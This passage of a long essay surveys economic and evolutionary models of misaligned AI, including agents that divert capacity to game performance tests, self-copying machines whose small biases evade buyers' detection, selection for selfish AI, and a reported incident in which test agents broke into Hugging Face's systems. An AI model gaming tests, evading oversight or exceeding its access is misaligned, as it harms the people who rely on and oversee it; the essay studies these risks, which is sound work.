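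Kosoy had made a similar exception in 2021, noting that AI systems with different users could interact in ways that leave all the users worse off. Kosoy also thought people could ask aligned AI to design more cooperative systems, and that uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves if they thought others might do the same. This could make agreements easier to reach and enforce, but it would help people less if they have little to offer in a bargain. The author who imagined the diplomats compared such people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. The monkeys' human advocates are loyal, but these advocates control less and less of the city's wealth and eventually can't keep the forest.

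### Would people put up with it?

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objected that gradual scenarios give people a passive role. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that these scenarios neglect social mechanisms, the recurring ways in which people and institutions respond to a technology and change its course. Jedlička criticizes both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička says both scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it.

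History suggests that people would resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that people respond to expectations as well as events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Fear of superhuman AI could lead societies to restrict the technology before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Countries would also respond differently. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, so a uniform global decline looks less likely.

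The charge that gradual scenarios lack social mechanisms is too broad. Kulveit and colleagues explain why firms replace workers and how companies can turn profits into political influence. Their example of students who avoid training as translators because they expect AI to take over is a self-fulfilling prophecy much like the bank run. Jedlička also says that social systems affect each other in Kasirzadeh's scenario, so it has mechanisms too.

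The narrower criticism that resistance gets too little attention in the scenarios is fair. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Their argument that workers lose their bargaining power applies mainly after automation, whereas the screenwriters went on strike while studios still needed them. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Jedlička doesn't specify when protest would succeed, so the paper gives a reason to expect a turbulent transition but doesn't show that people would keep their influence.

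### Where the four views part

The table lists each view's predictions on five disputed questions. "Familiar causes" stands for the view of Christiano, Shulman and Davidson. Few people have answered all five questions, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Market failure | Competitive pressure | Gradual disempowerment | Familiar causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do prices restrain misaligned machines? | Yes, if prices include the harm and buyers can judge what they get | No, if the machines can supply one another | Less and less, as people's share of spending falls | Not reliably, because misaligned machines can deceive their owners |
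| Does competition select against serving people? | No, as long as people are informed customers with money | Yes, wherever serving them costs speed or profit | Yes, once institutions no longer need them | Only weakly, if AI is aligned |
| Do deployed systems cause harm that nobody intends? | Yes, in limited cases that economists can measure | Yes, and replacing one firm with another changes little | Yes, mildly at first and more as automation spreads | Yes, but the worst harm needs misaligned AI or a few powerful people |
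| Does ownership keep people in charge? | It protects owners, while others depend on redistribution | Not if owners must give up control to compete | Only while the state still answers to people | Yes, if AI is aligned, though perhaps only a few people |
| Does correction work? | Often, through taxes, disclosure and competition law | Only if the rules bind all competitors | Only if people act before they lose their influence | Usually, if aligned AI warns people and the main powers can agree |

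## Do prices restrain machines that promote their own spread?

In the production web and in Alexander's ascended economy, automated companies stop serving people once the companies can make things for one another. A defender of markets would expect prices to prevent this. A machine that spends its time building more machines makes less that people will pay for, so it should earn less and lose business to machines that serve customers.

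The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023) by asking for a formal model, which he said he would find more useful than verbal arguments. Economists have since built at least two models of whole economies in which prices adjust until supply matches demand. These models give different results for how far prices restrain misaligned machines.

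### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy that produces output from hardware and electricity. The supply of electricity is fixed, and hardware lasts for one period. Output can become consumption goods or new hardware. People own the electricity and the firms, and spend what they earn on consumption goods.

Each firm runs one machine, a unit of hardware with software on it. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, but the software determines what the machine makes. A machine of type h first builds h copies of itself, software included, and then makes consumption goods with its remaining capacity.

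Ely and Szentes leave the production function general. To illustrate their result with a function that is not theirs, let output be 4HE/(H + E), where H is hardware and E is electricity, which is fixed at 1. After replacing the hardware, people can consume 4H/(H + 1) − H, which is largest when H = 1. When H = 3, replacing the hardware takes the entire output.

| | Efficient economy | Machine-only economy |
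|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 3 |
| Consumption | 1 | 0 |
| Copies each machine makes of itself | 1 | 1 |
| Price of electricity | 1 | 0 |

The machine-only economy produces 50% more, but all of it is hardware that replaces existing hardware. People still own the electricity, but it is now worth nothing.

A small bias is enough to turn the efficient economy into the other one. Suppose every machine in the efficient economy starts making 1.01 copies of itself and firms keep them all running. Consumption falls from 1 to 0.99, which people might not notice. After 70 generations, twice as much hardware shares the same electricity, and consumption is about 0.65. After about 110 generations, it reaches zero. Firms could avoid this by scrapping the surplus machines, and a bias of 1% would then reduce consumption by only 1%. But machines with a larger bias would replace those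 with a smaller one, so consumption would keep falling. Ely and Szentes report that free scrapping makes the analysis more cumbersome but leaves it qualitatively the same.

### When buyers can read the code

Copying errors sometimes produce a slightly different machine, a mutant. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium *evolutionarily stable* if a small number of mutants can't outgrow the other machines. Since machines in equilibrium replace themselves one for one, a mutant spreads if it leaves more than one descendant on average.

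Suppose first that buyers know exactly what each machine will do. In the example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumption goods each cost 1. A firm with an efficient machine makes one consumption good and one new machine, which together sell for 2, enough to cover the old machine and the electricity. Now suppose a mutant machine makes 1.01 copies of itself and 0.99 consumption goods. Buyers recognize the copies and refuse to pay for them. A firm that ran the mutant would earn 0.99 and pay 1 for electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged.

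This works only if buyers pay less for mutants. If they paid 1 for every machine, the firm would earn 0.99 + 1.01 = 2 and break even, so it would have no reason to stop the mutant from multiplying. The allocation would still be efficient at these prices, by the First Welfare Theorem, but it would not be stable. Ely and Szentes therefore prove only that, with full transparency, some equilibrium prices make the efficient outcome stable.

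If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity. Any mutant that makes more copies spreads, and only the machine-only economy is stable. In that economy, a mutant that made some consumption goods would leave less than one copy and die out. No mutant could leave more than one copy, because each machine gets only enough electricity to make one.

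### Why an accurate reading isn't enough

Real buyers would probably have partial information about the machines. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see a reading equal to the number of machines a firm's machine has made plus a random error. In equilibrium all machines are efficient, so buyers assume that a machine is efficient unless they see a reading that only a mutant could produce.

Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, and its likelihood falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at 0.1. An efficient machine's reading then never exceeds 1.1. If a mutant makes 1.01 copies, its reading exceeds 1.1 only when the error is above 0.09, which happens once in 200 times. Even if buyers destroy all the mutant's copies whenever this happens, the mutant leaves about 1.005 copies on average (1.01 × 0.995).

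| Extra copies the mutant makes | Chance of an impossible reading | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.9188 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.5500 |

Large mutations die out, but small enough ones always spread, because a mutation a tenth of the size brings a tenth of the reproductive advantage and only a hundredth of the risk of detection. More accurate readings lower the size below which mutations spread, but do not reduce it to zero.

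The general proof uses the same comparison. Let a be the largest possible error, G(z) the probability that the error is below z, and g the error's probability density. A mutant that makes h copies leaves at least h × G(1 + a − h) of them. At h = 1 this product equals 1 and rises with h at the rate G(a) − g(a). G(a) is 1 because the error never exceeds a, and g(a) is 0 because the density is continuous and is 0 above a. The rate is therefore 1, so some mutant just above h = 1 leaves more than one copy. The calculation already assumes that buyers destroy everything they detect, so a harsher penalty can't prevent this.

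Ely and Szentes conclude that with any opacity at all, the only stable equilibrium has zero human consumption. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a related condition in a different evolutionary model. There, selection can favour aligned behaviour that puts an AI system at a disadvantage, if people direct their rewards at the systems that show it. If self-directed systems get the same rewards, the aligned ones are left with only the disadvantage.

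### How much depends on the assumptions

The jump from perfect to nearly perfect knowledge is surprisingly abrupt, partly because of how the errors are distributed. Suppose that all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely. A mutant that makes 1% more copies then produces an impossible reading 5% of the time and leaves fewer than one copy on average. Mutants with smaller increases also leave fewer than one, because the chance of detection now shrinks only in proportion to the size of the mutation. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming a continuous density. Their assumption seems reasonable for most instruments, which rarely make their largest possible error. Still, the result depends on how often extreme errors happen as well as on whether errors happen.

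The theorem also describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In the table's example, even the fastest-spreading mutant takes about 140 generations to double its share while it is rare. If the errors were ten times smaller, it would take about 14,000. Better measurement can therefore delay the spread by many generations, although a generation of software may be short.

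Inspection and recall could restrain mutants more than buyers do in the model. Suppose a regulator scraps every new machine whose parent had a reading above 1.09. This removes about 0.5% of the copies made by efficient machines, compared with 2% of those made by a mutant that produces 1% more copies. The mutant then leaves 0.990 copies for every 0.995 that an efficient machine leaves, so its share of the population shrinks. Machines would have to make slightly more than one copy each to replace those scrapped, which is a small drawback compared with the stability gained.

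No single buyer has a reason to apply this rule. When mutants are extremely rare, a machine with a reading of 1.095 is almost certainly a good one, and a firm that threw it away would bear the cost while everybody shared the benefit. This suggests that the market fails partly because containing mutants is a public good. The regulator's rule would work less well if machines learned to falsify their readings, which the machines in the model can't do.

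Firms could also avoid many copying errors without understanding the software, by installing every copy from one master version and checking that the two are identical. In the model, errors accumulate because each machine passes on its own code. This assumption fits an economy in which AI systems train their successors better than one in which companies distribute copies of a finished program. Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI to train AI as the present-day counterpart of their machines.

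Cowen raised three other objections, to an earlier draft, in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. The first concerns constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Cowen thought rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The model already includes some of this effect, since electricity is fixed and hardware in the example can't grow beyond 3. Steeper costs would probably lower that ceiling, but they wouldn't obviously protect efficient machines, because a mutant competes with other machines that face the same costs.

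Cowen also objected that the model lets people destroy the mutants they detect but not offer the machines a contract. Economists have long studied how to pay an agent whose work they can't fully observe. *Alignment as equilibrium design* applies similar thinking to AI, starting from the economist Gary Becker's model of offenders who weigh what they gain from a crime against the likely punishment. But each machine in Ely and Szentes's model follows a number in its code without weighing consequences, so no reward would change what it does. A contract could still influence the firms that sell the machines, for example by making them liable for what the machines' descendants do.

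The third suggestion was to consider mutants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. These might limit the spread of the self-promoting machines, but they might also drive out the useful ones. No one has modeled either possibility yet.

Other assumptions favour people. They can unplug any machine, and Chassang (2026) notes in *Interactive Alignment* that people stay in control throughout here, whereas his own model removes human control. Consumption still falls to zero because each firm acts alone and can't identify which machine to unplug.

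### An agent that weighs profit against a score

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies software that does respond to rewards. In the model, each firm has an AI agent that controls a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent spends an amount a on useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that nobody authorized. For instance, a coding agent might work on passing its performance tests without delivering the software its owner wants.

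The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values the score it gets from the unauthorized task. The owner knows this and cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. An agent that diverts anything keeps diverting until the two uses are equally rewarding at the margin:

m(X)Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting a little more. Πₐ is the extra profit that another unit of useful work would bring, X is the total amount that all agents in the economy divert, and m(X) is the fraction of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The right side is what the agent gains. The weight ψ (psi) measures how much the agent values the score, and b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal. If the left side is larger even at b = 0, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent with a misaligned objective may behave exactly as its owner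 wishes.

Prices affect the agents through Πₐ. If all agents divert more capacity to the unauthorized task, less useful AI work is available, so firms have less for their employees to do and want to hire fewer of them. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until firms hire everyone. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which draws some of the diverted capacity back. Pinter calls this the *price-discipline channel*, and it restrains the agents even though their owners can't stop them directly.

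The other channel runs through m(X). Diversion at one firm can harm the rest, especially if they share systems. Pinter cites a study of 2,232 American hospitals that detected network disruptions at 759 of them just after a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. In the model, more diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Firms then expect to keep less of their profit, while the agent's score keeps its value, so diversion becomes relatively more attractive. If the loss reduced the score and the profit in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

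In Pinter's example, automation reduces diversion even though it weakens price discipline, which depends partly on wages. When the share of tasks that need human labour drops from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, while output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%. Diversion falls because AI can do more of the tasks, so using it for useful work pays better. Firms might respond by installing more capacity, which could raise diversion again.

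### Two equilibria from the same agents

When the feedback from common risk is strong, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, capacity and output without diversion both equal 1, and a disaster destroys 99% of output. The diversion levels in the table come from the paper, and the other values are calculated from the model's equations.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
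|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Profit from another unit of useful work, Πₐ | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit firms expect to keep, m(X) | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Expected human consumption | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Prices do work against diversion in the high-diversion column, where useful work is about five times as profitable as in the low-diversion column. But firms expect to lose 98% of that profit, so the agent has little reason to care about it. Behaving is worthwhile if each agent expects the others to behave, but pursuing the score is the better choice if each expects the others to misbehave.

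The middle column is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If agents come to expect slightly more diversion than 35%, they divert more than they expected, revise their expectations upwards and end at the high level. If they expect slightly less, they end at the low level. Pinter offers this as a test of stability, not a description of how a real economy would move.

In this example ψ is 0.023. Below about 0.017 the only equilibrium has no diversion, and above about 0.027 only the high-diversion equilibrium remains. A small change in what its agents value could therefore move an economy from a little diversion to a great deal. Pinter also shows that there cannot be multiple equilibria if a certain combination of the parameters is below 1. This combination grows with the size of the potential loss and with how strongly diversion raises the risk. Here it is about 1.7, so the condition is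 not met.

The agents in these examples are too small to affect wages or the risk of disaster. If one provider controlled the AI of many firms, it would take both into account. Useful work raises its clients' wage bills, which would encourage diversion, but diversion also endangers all their profits, which would discourage it. Having only a few AI providers could therefore either increase or reduce diversion.

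### Too much AI in one sector, too little in another

The owners in the model decide how much AI capacity to install, knowing that their agents will divert some of it. With only one sector, they install too much because each owner takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. When all of them expand, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and the agents divert more. The extra diversion also makes a disaster more likely, which further reduces the value of useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, a marginal unit of capacity costs 0.200 to install and is worth the same to its owner, but only 0.141 to society. The best level of capacity is 14% below the market level.

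The risk of disaster is an ordinary externality, like the delay on Pigou's narrow road. The wage effect is less familiar as an externality, because a change in wages normally just moves money between employers and workers. The wage effect matters here because it changes the behaviour of agents that nobody can fully control. Greenwald and Stiglitz's theorem covers cases like this, where hidden behaviour makes an otherwise competitive market inefficient.

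The result can reverse with two sectors. Suppose people need software and devices together, and software agents divert a lot while device agents divert hardly anything. If device makers install more AI capacity, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so useful work on software pays better and the software agents divert less. Device makers ignore this benefit, so they install too little AI capacity.

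In Pinter's example, agents divert 61% of the capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Another unit of capacity raises total diversion by 0.63 units in the first sector and lowers it by 0.02 units in the second. A small government charge on AI capacity therefore helps people if it applies only to the first sector and harms them if it applies only to the second. A charge on both sectors equal to a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity benefits people, but only as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption.

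This exception is fairly robust within the model. Pinter tried 27 combinations of how much the agents value their scores, and expanding the low-diversion sector helped people in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, total diversion rose, but the gain in production outweighed the added risk. The exception disappears once buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, since a shortage of software then raises its price too little. To set the right charges, a government would need detailed knowledge of both sectors, and Hayek raised a similar objection to central planning.

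### Paying to check the agents

Owners can also spend money on verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for software that doesn't work. In the model, this lowers ψ and reduces diversion, but if every firm does it, useful production expands, wages rise and some of the gain disappears. If diversion brought no risk of disaster, owners would buy slightly too much verification, because each overlooks this effect. With a risk of disaster, verification also benefits everyone else, and that benefit may or may not outweigh the effect owners overlook.

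The result is clearer when all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output is at first unchanged, while agents divert less and the risk of disaster falls. People are better off, even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not have helped them. This suggests that regulators should look at the ratio of spending on control to spending on capacity, not just whether firms do some testing.

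Nobody has measured how much real AI agents value scores over profits. To roughly estimate the magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, labelled as versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to assess a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model answered three times. From their central answers, Pinter calculated that agents would divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and that the chance of a disaster would be 0.1% to 1.3%. The feedback from common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The parameter combination that must be below 1 to guarantee a single equilibrium never exceeded about 0.02.

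These figures are weak evidence that diversion is low. The language models supplied the level of diversion without common risk, so the calculation mostly returned their guesses. Their answers are opinions about software much like themselves, and the twelve answers came from four models with overlapping training data, so they are far from independent. Pinter had to assume other parameters without asking the models about them, and couldn't verify which versions had replied. In two of the 36 scenarios the models proposed, the chance of a disaster was much higher, at about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also produce an economy with three equilibria by combining values from within the ranges that one model gave, although no model had proposed that combination.

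The exercise provides a list of things to measure. The most useful would be how much capacity AI agents now divert and how that changes when firms alter their rewards or market prices move.

### What makes the models disagree

Prices work differently in the two models. In Ely and Szentes's model, a price has to separate good machines from bad ones, so its effectiveness is limited by the information behind it. In Pinter's, a change in wages or product prices alters what each agent gains from useful work, whether or not anyone has inspected that agent. This can discipline agents without transparency, but only if they care about profit. An agent that valued only its score would divert everything at any wage. Ely and Szentes's machines don't respond to prices either, and are affected by them only through the electricity that firms choose to provide.

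Diverted resources also have different effects in the two models. Capacity that Pinter's agents spend on gaming a test produces nothing further. In the low-diversion equilibrium, agents divert 3% of capacity, which lowers output by about 0.6% before any disaster. In Ely and Szentes's economy, diverted output becomes more machines that divert output, so a bias of 1% can eventually consume everything. Ely and Szentes let natural selection change what machines do, whereas Pinter holds the agents' objectives fixed.

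A real economy could combine the two. Suppose firms choose their next AI agents partly by test scores, and agents that place more weight on scores do better on the tests. Those agents would spread, and the average ψ would rise with each generation. Prices would restrain each generation as Pinter describes, until ψ passed the level at which the low-diversion equilibrium disappears. If firms instead chose agents by actual profit, selection could push ψ down. Whether price discipline lasts may depend on how firms choose the next generation of agents, and on whether the current generation can influence that choice.

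## Does competition select against AI systems that serve people?

Companies keep the AI systems that do well for them, drop the others and build new systems from the ones they keep. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that this process will favour selfish systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that people do the selecting, much as they did when they bred dogs from wolves, and can select for obedience.

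### Wild or domesticated

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how fast the variants multiply. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions. He thinks competition among companies and armed forces will then favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could meet these conditions but deny that meeting them determines which traits will spread. A breeder chooses traits with foresight, so even ruthless competition among AI companies could favour docile systems if customers want them. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went feral, reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

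The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of a new major transition in evolution, and Boudry answered that today's AI is "domesticated, not feral". Chassang sees early signs of evolution in an incident that year, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared discoveries on a message board, and later ones adopted an earlier agent's mistaken view of how OpenAI would score their task. Another agent called the break-in unethical and refused to take part. Ideas spread among the agents, but the reports don't suggest that any agent made full copies of itself.

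Both sides could be right about different situations. Much depends on whether people still select the AI systems and whether they can see what they are selecting.

### Beer for people or more farms

Chassang's own model assumes that people have lost control and AI agents run the whole economy. In his farming game, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and an AI agent manages each one. Every round, each barley farm meets a random hops farm. If their agents agree to trade, the two farms make beer, and each agent decides how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms then close, and the farms that invested most tend to win the new ones. A new farm inherits the rules of the farm that won it. People choose the rules at the start but have no influence afterwards, and a farm gains nothing by sending them beer.

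Suppose every farm is a simple altruist, meaning it sends half its beer to people and trades with anyone. If one farm turns selfish and sends people nothing, it can invest twice as much as each of the others, so it wins about twice as many new farms. Its descendants also send nothing and outgrow the altruists until people get no beer.

Farms could resist this by refusing to trade with selfish farms, since no farm can make beer alone. A first-order enforcer shares its beer and trades only with farms that share theirs. Selfish farms among first-order enforcers find no partners and die out. But when there are no selfish farms to reject, a farm that shares without checking its partners does just as well as an enforcer, so farms that don't check can become common by chance. Once they make up more than half of all farms, a selfish newcomer can trade more than half the time and keep all its beer.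 It then has more to invest than a farm that always trades but gives half its beer away.

Refusing to trade with careless farms doesn't solve the problem, because nobody checks whether farms follow this additional rule. Chassang proves that no finite series of such rules is evolutionarily stable, but a population of selfish farms is.

A recursive rule avoids this weakness. Recursive enforcers refuse to trade with any farm whose rules are weaker than their own, and a farm without the recursive rule counts as having weaker rules. Suppose the enforcers send half their beer to people, and a fraction x of all farms have weaker rules. An enforcer then invests (1 − x)/2 on average, while a farm with weaker rules invests at most x, so the enforcers win as long as x is below a third.

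### Strict and pragmatic enforcers

In a small population, chance can push the share of selfish farms above that third. Enforcers then become less common, and they recover only if chance brings them back above two thirds. With ten farms, one of which changes hands at a time, Chassang's formulas give a single selfish farm a (2/3)⁹ chance, or 2.6%, of taking over a population of enforcers. A single enforcer has a (1/3)⁹ chance, or 1 in 19,683, of taking over a selfish population. If each type very rarely turns into the other, and at the same rate, the farms are all enforcers only about 0.2% of the time, and less often if there are more farms.

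Chassang therefore proposes *pragmatic* enforcers, which change their behavior depending on how common they are. In his numerical example, they trade with everyone while they make up less than half of all farms, and only with one another once they exceed half. They send people no beer until they make up 85% of farms, then gradually increase the share they send to half their beer at 95%. The table shows how much an average farm invests if a successful trade gives it one unit of beer.

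| Enforcers' share of farms | Strict enforcer | Its selfish rival | Pragmatic enforcer | Its selfish rival | Share of beer a pragmatic enforcer sends to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 25% |

Pragmatic enforcers never invest less than their selfish rivals, so if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the farms are all pragmatic at least half the time. But people who depend on the beer could starve while their protectors build up to 85%. Chassang also considers equal mutation rates optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a rule than to rediscover it.

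### The farming game with language models

Chassang then let a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, make every farm's decisions. He ran each set of starting rules ten times, with 100 farms over 100 rounds, and replaced 40 farms per round. Each farm had a written constitution of up to ten principles, which was also its only memory, so notes on which seeds grew well had to share that space with promises to people. After every round, the model had a 25% chance of rewriting one principle from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. It then revised the whole list.

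All four constitutions began with a promise to send people at least half the beer, but the pragmatic one lowered the share to 30% if the trading partner made no such promise. It also relaxed its trading rules whenever farms had sent people less than 40% of their beer in the previous round.

| Starting rules | Beer sent to people | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
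| First-order enforcement | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Recursive enforcement kept more farms generous, but it blocked so many trades that people received hardly more beer than under first-order enforcement. Pragmatic enforcement did best, including when Chassang used two smaller models. None of the rules stopped the decline. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with one of the first three sets sent people only about 6% of their beer. They seldom dropped their promises outright. More often, they weakened them, made them conditional, or replaced them with notes on seeds and growth.

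Competition may not be the only cause of this decline. Chassang ran no version in which farms closed and expanded at random, so repeated rewriting could have weakened the promises even without competition. The simulation gives stronger evidence that refusing to trade slows the loss. This method requires agents to see the rules their partners actually follow, and Chassang acknowledges that it can't work if a few integrated producers dominate the economy.

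### When people choose which systems to rescue

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, published by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao in November 2026, presents a model in which people keep some influence. It describes families of AI copies that share the same software. A self-directed copy uses all its resources to make more copies, while an aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on serving people. In each generation, a shock, such as a software failure, hits the whole family at once with probability p. People then restore some of the copies, favoring those that served them.

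Suppose people always choose correctly and the copies can't repair themselves. If a fraction f of a family is aligned, a shock multiplies the family's size by an amount proportional to f, and a normal generation multiplies it by an amount proportional to 1 − cf. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors, which is p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf) plus a constant. This is largest at f = p/c. If the chance of a shock is 2% (p = 0.02) and serving people reduces a copy's reproduction by 10% (c = 0.1), selection favours families in which 20% of the copies are aligned. A family with no aligned copies would grow faster until the first shock and then disappear.

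People's mistakes and self-repair both weaken this incentive. In the next table, an accuracy of 90% means people restore 90% of aligned copies and 10% of self-directed ones. The entries come from the model's formula, with the same shock risk and cost.

| People's accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% aligned | 10% | 0.4% |
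| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection favours some alignment only if accuracy exceeds about 86%, even when the copies depend on people completely. Once self-repair reaches about 20% of human capacity, selection favours no alignment at any accuracy. This agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions serve people as long as they need them, except that here the incentive to serve people can disappear long before the copies stop needing them.

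The conditions can also erode over time. Families may put resources into repairing themselves, and once repair protects them more per unit of resources than serving people does, the share of aligned copies that selection favours falls abruptly to zero. If the AI population grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, there may be too little help to go around. People may also stop checking which copies served them, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

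The analysis so far assumes that people help only after a shock. If they also reward copies in normal times, selection can favour complete alignment. At 95% accuracy, each reward would have to be worth slightly more than 11% of a copy's normal output for aligned copies to gain more in extra rewards than they spend on serving people. That supports the economists' view, as long as people can judge what they get and still have the means to reward it.

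Having some aligned AI may also not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI reduces human population growth and aligned AI increases it. In one of their examples, people survive only if at least 32% of AI copies are aligned in the long run. They ran this example 1,000 times from the same starting position, each time with a different random sequence of shocks, and the aligned share rose above 32% in time to save people in 52% of runs. The 52% figure depends on invented parameters, but the example shows that early luck can decide the outcome.

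### Getting what the market pays for

Breeding bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found a similar side effect in AI agents. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, which are a model's standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

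In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. A typical agent wrote about 310 tokens at first, so in the second market it lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
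| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nobody told the agents about the payments or how they were performing, so they couldn't have been scheming. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread because they saved money, and agents that skip the intermediate steps make more mistakes. In the version with random replacement, which Chassang's simulation lacked, rewording alone tended to raise accuracy, although ten runs were too few to be sure. Selection therefore caused the collapse in the second market.

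Pilgrim and colleagues designed a market that paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, so their result doesn't show that competition generally makes AI worse. The same process produced highly accurate agents when mistakes were expensive. Real customers who checked the answers would stop buying bad ones, but many customers can't or don't check.

### Learning from an audience's choices

In El and Zou's experiment, the audience couldn't check either. GPT-4o mini played every audience member and saw only the messages, not the product descriptions, biographies or news articles they were based on. The two models trained on its choices were small, with 8 billion parameters each. One trained model advertised a "soft and flexible silicone" watch case although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article's figure was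 at least 78.

The table gives the rates of harmful content before and after training that included the audience's comments. The averages cover both models and both training methods. People in the second audience were described only by characteristics such as age, education and income, instead of by short biographies.

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama | Average change, first audience | Average change, second audience |
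|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +10% | +19% |
| Election disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +22% | −6% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% | +71% | +9% |

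Large relative changes can come from a handful of messages. Each model wrote 1,024 test messages per task, so the 40% rise in Llama's encouragement of unsafe behaviour was from about 10 posts to 14, which could easily be chance. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189%, from about 17 posts to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's social media disinformation fell by 29%, from about 80 posts to 57.

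Errors by the checking model, GPT-4o, also matter more when rates are low. Human annotators agreed with it on 18 of 20 examples for four of the five kinds of content, and on 16 of 20 for the fifth, unsafe encouragement. A test with about ten harmless examples of each kind can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, and the measured rate of misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches was close to that.

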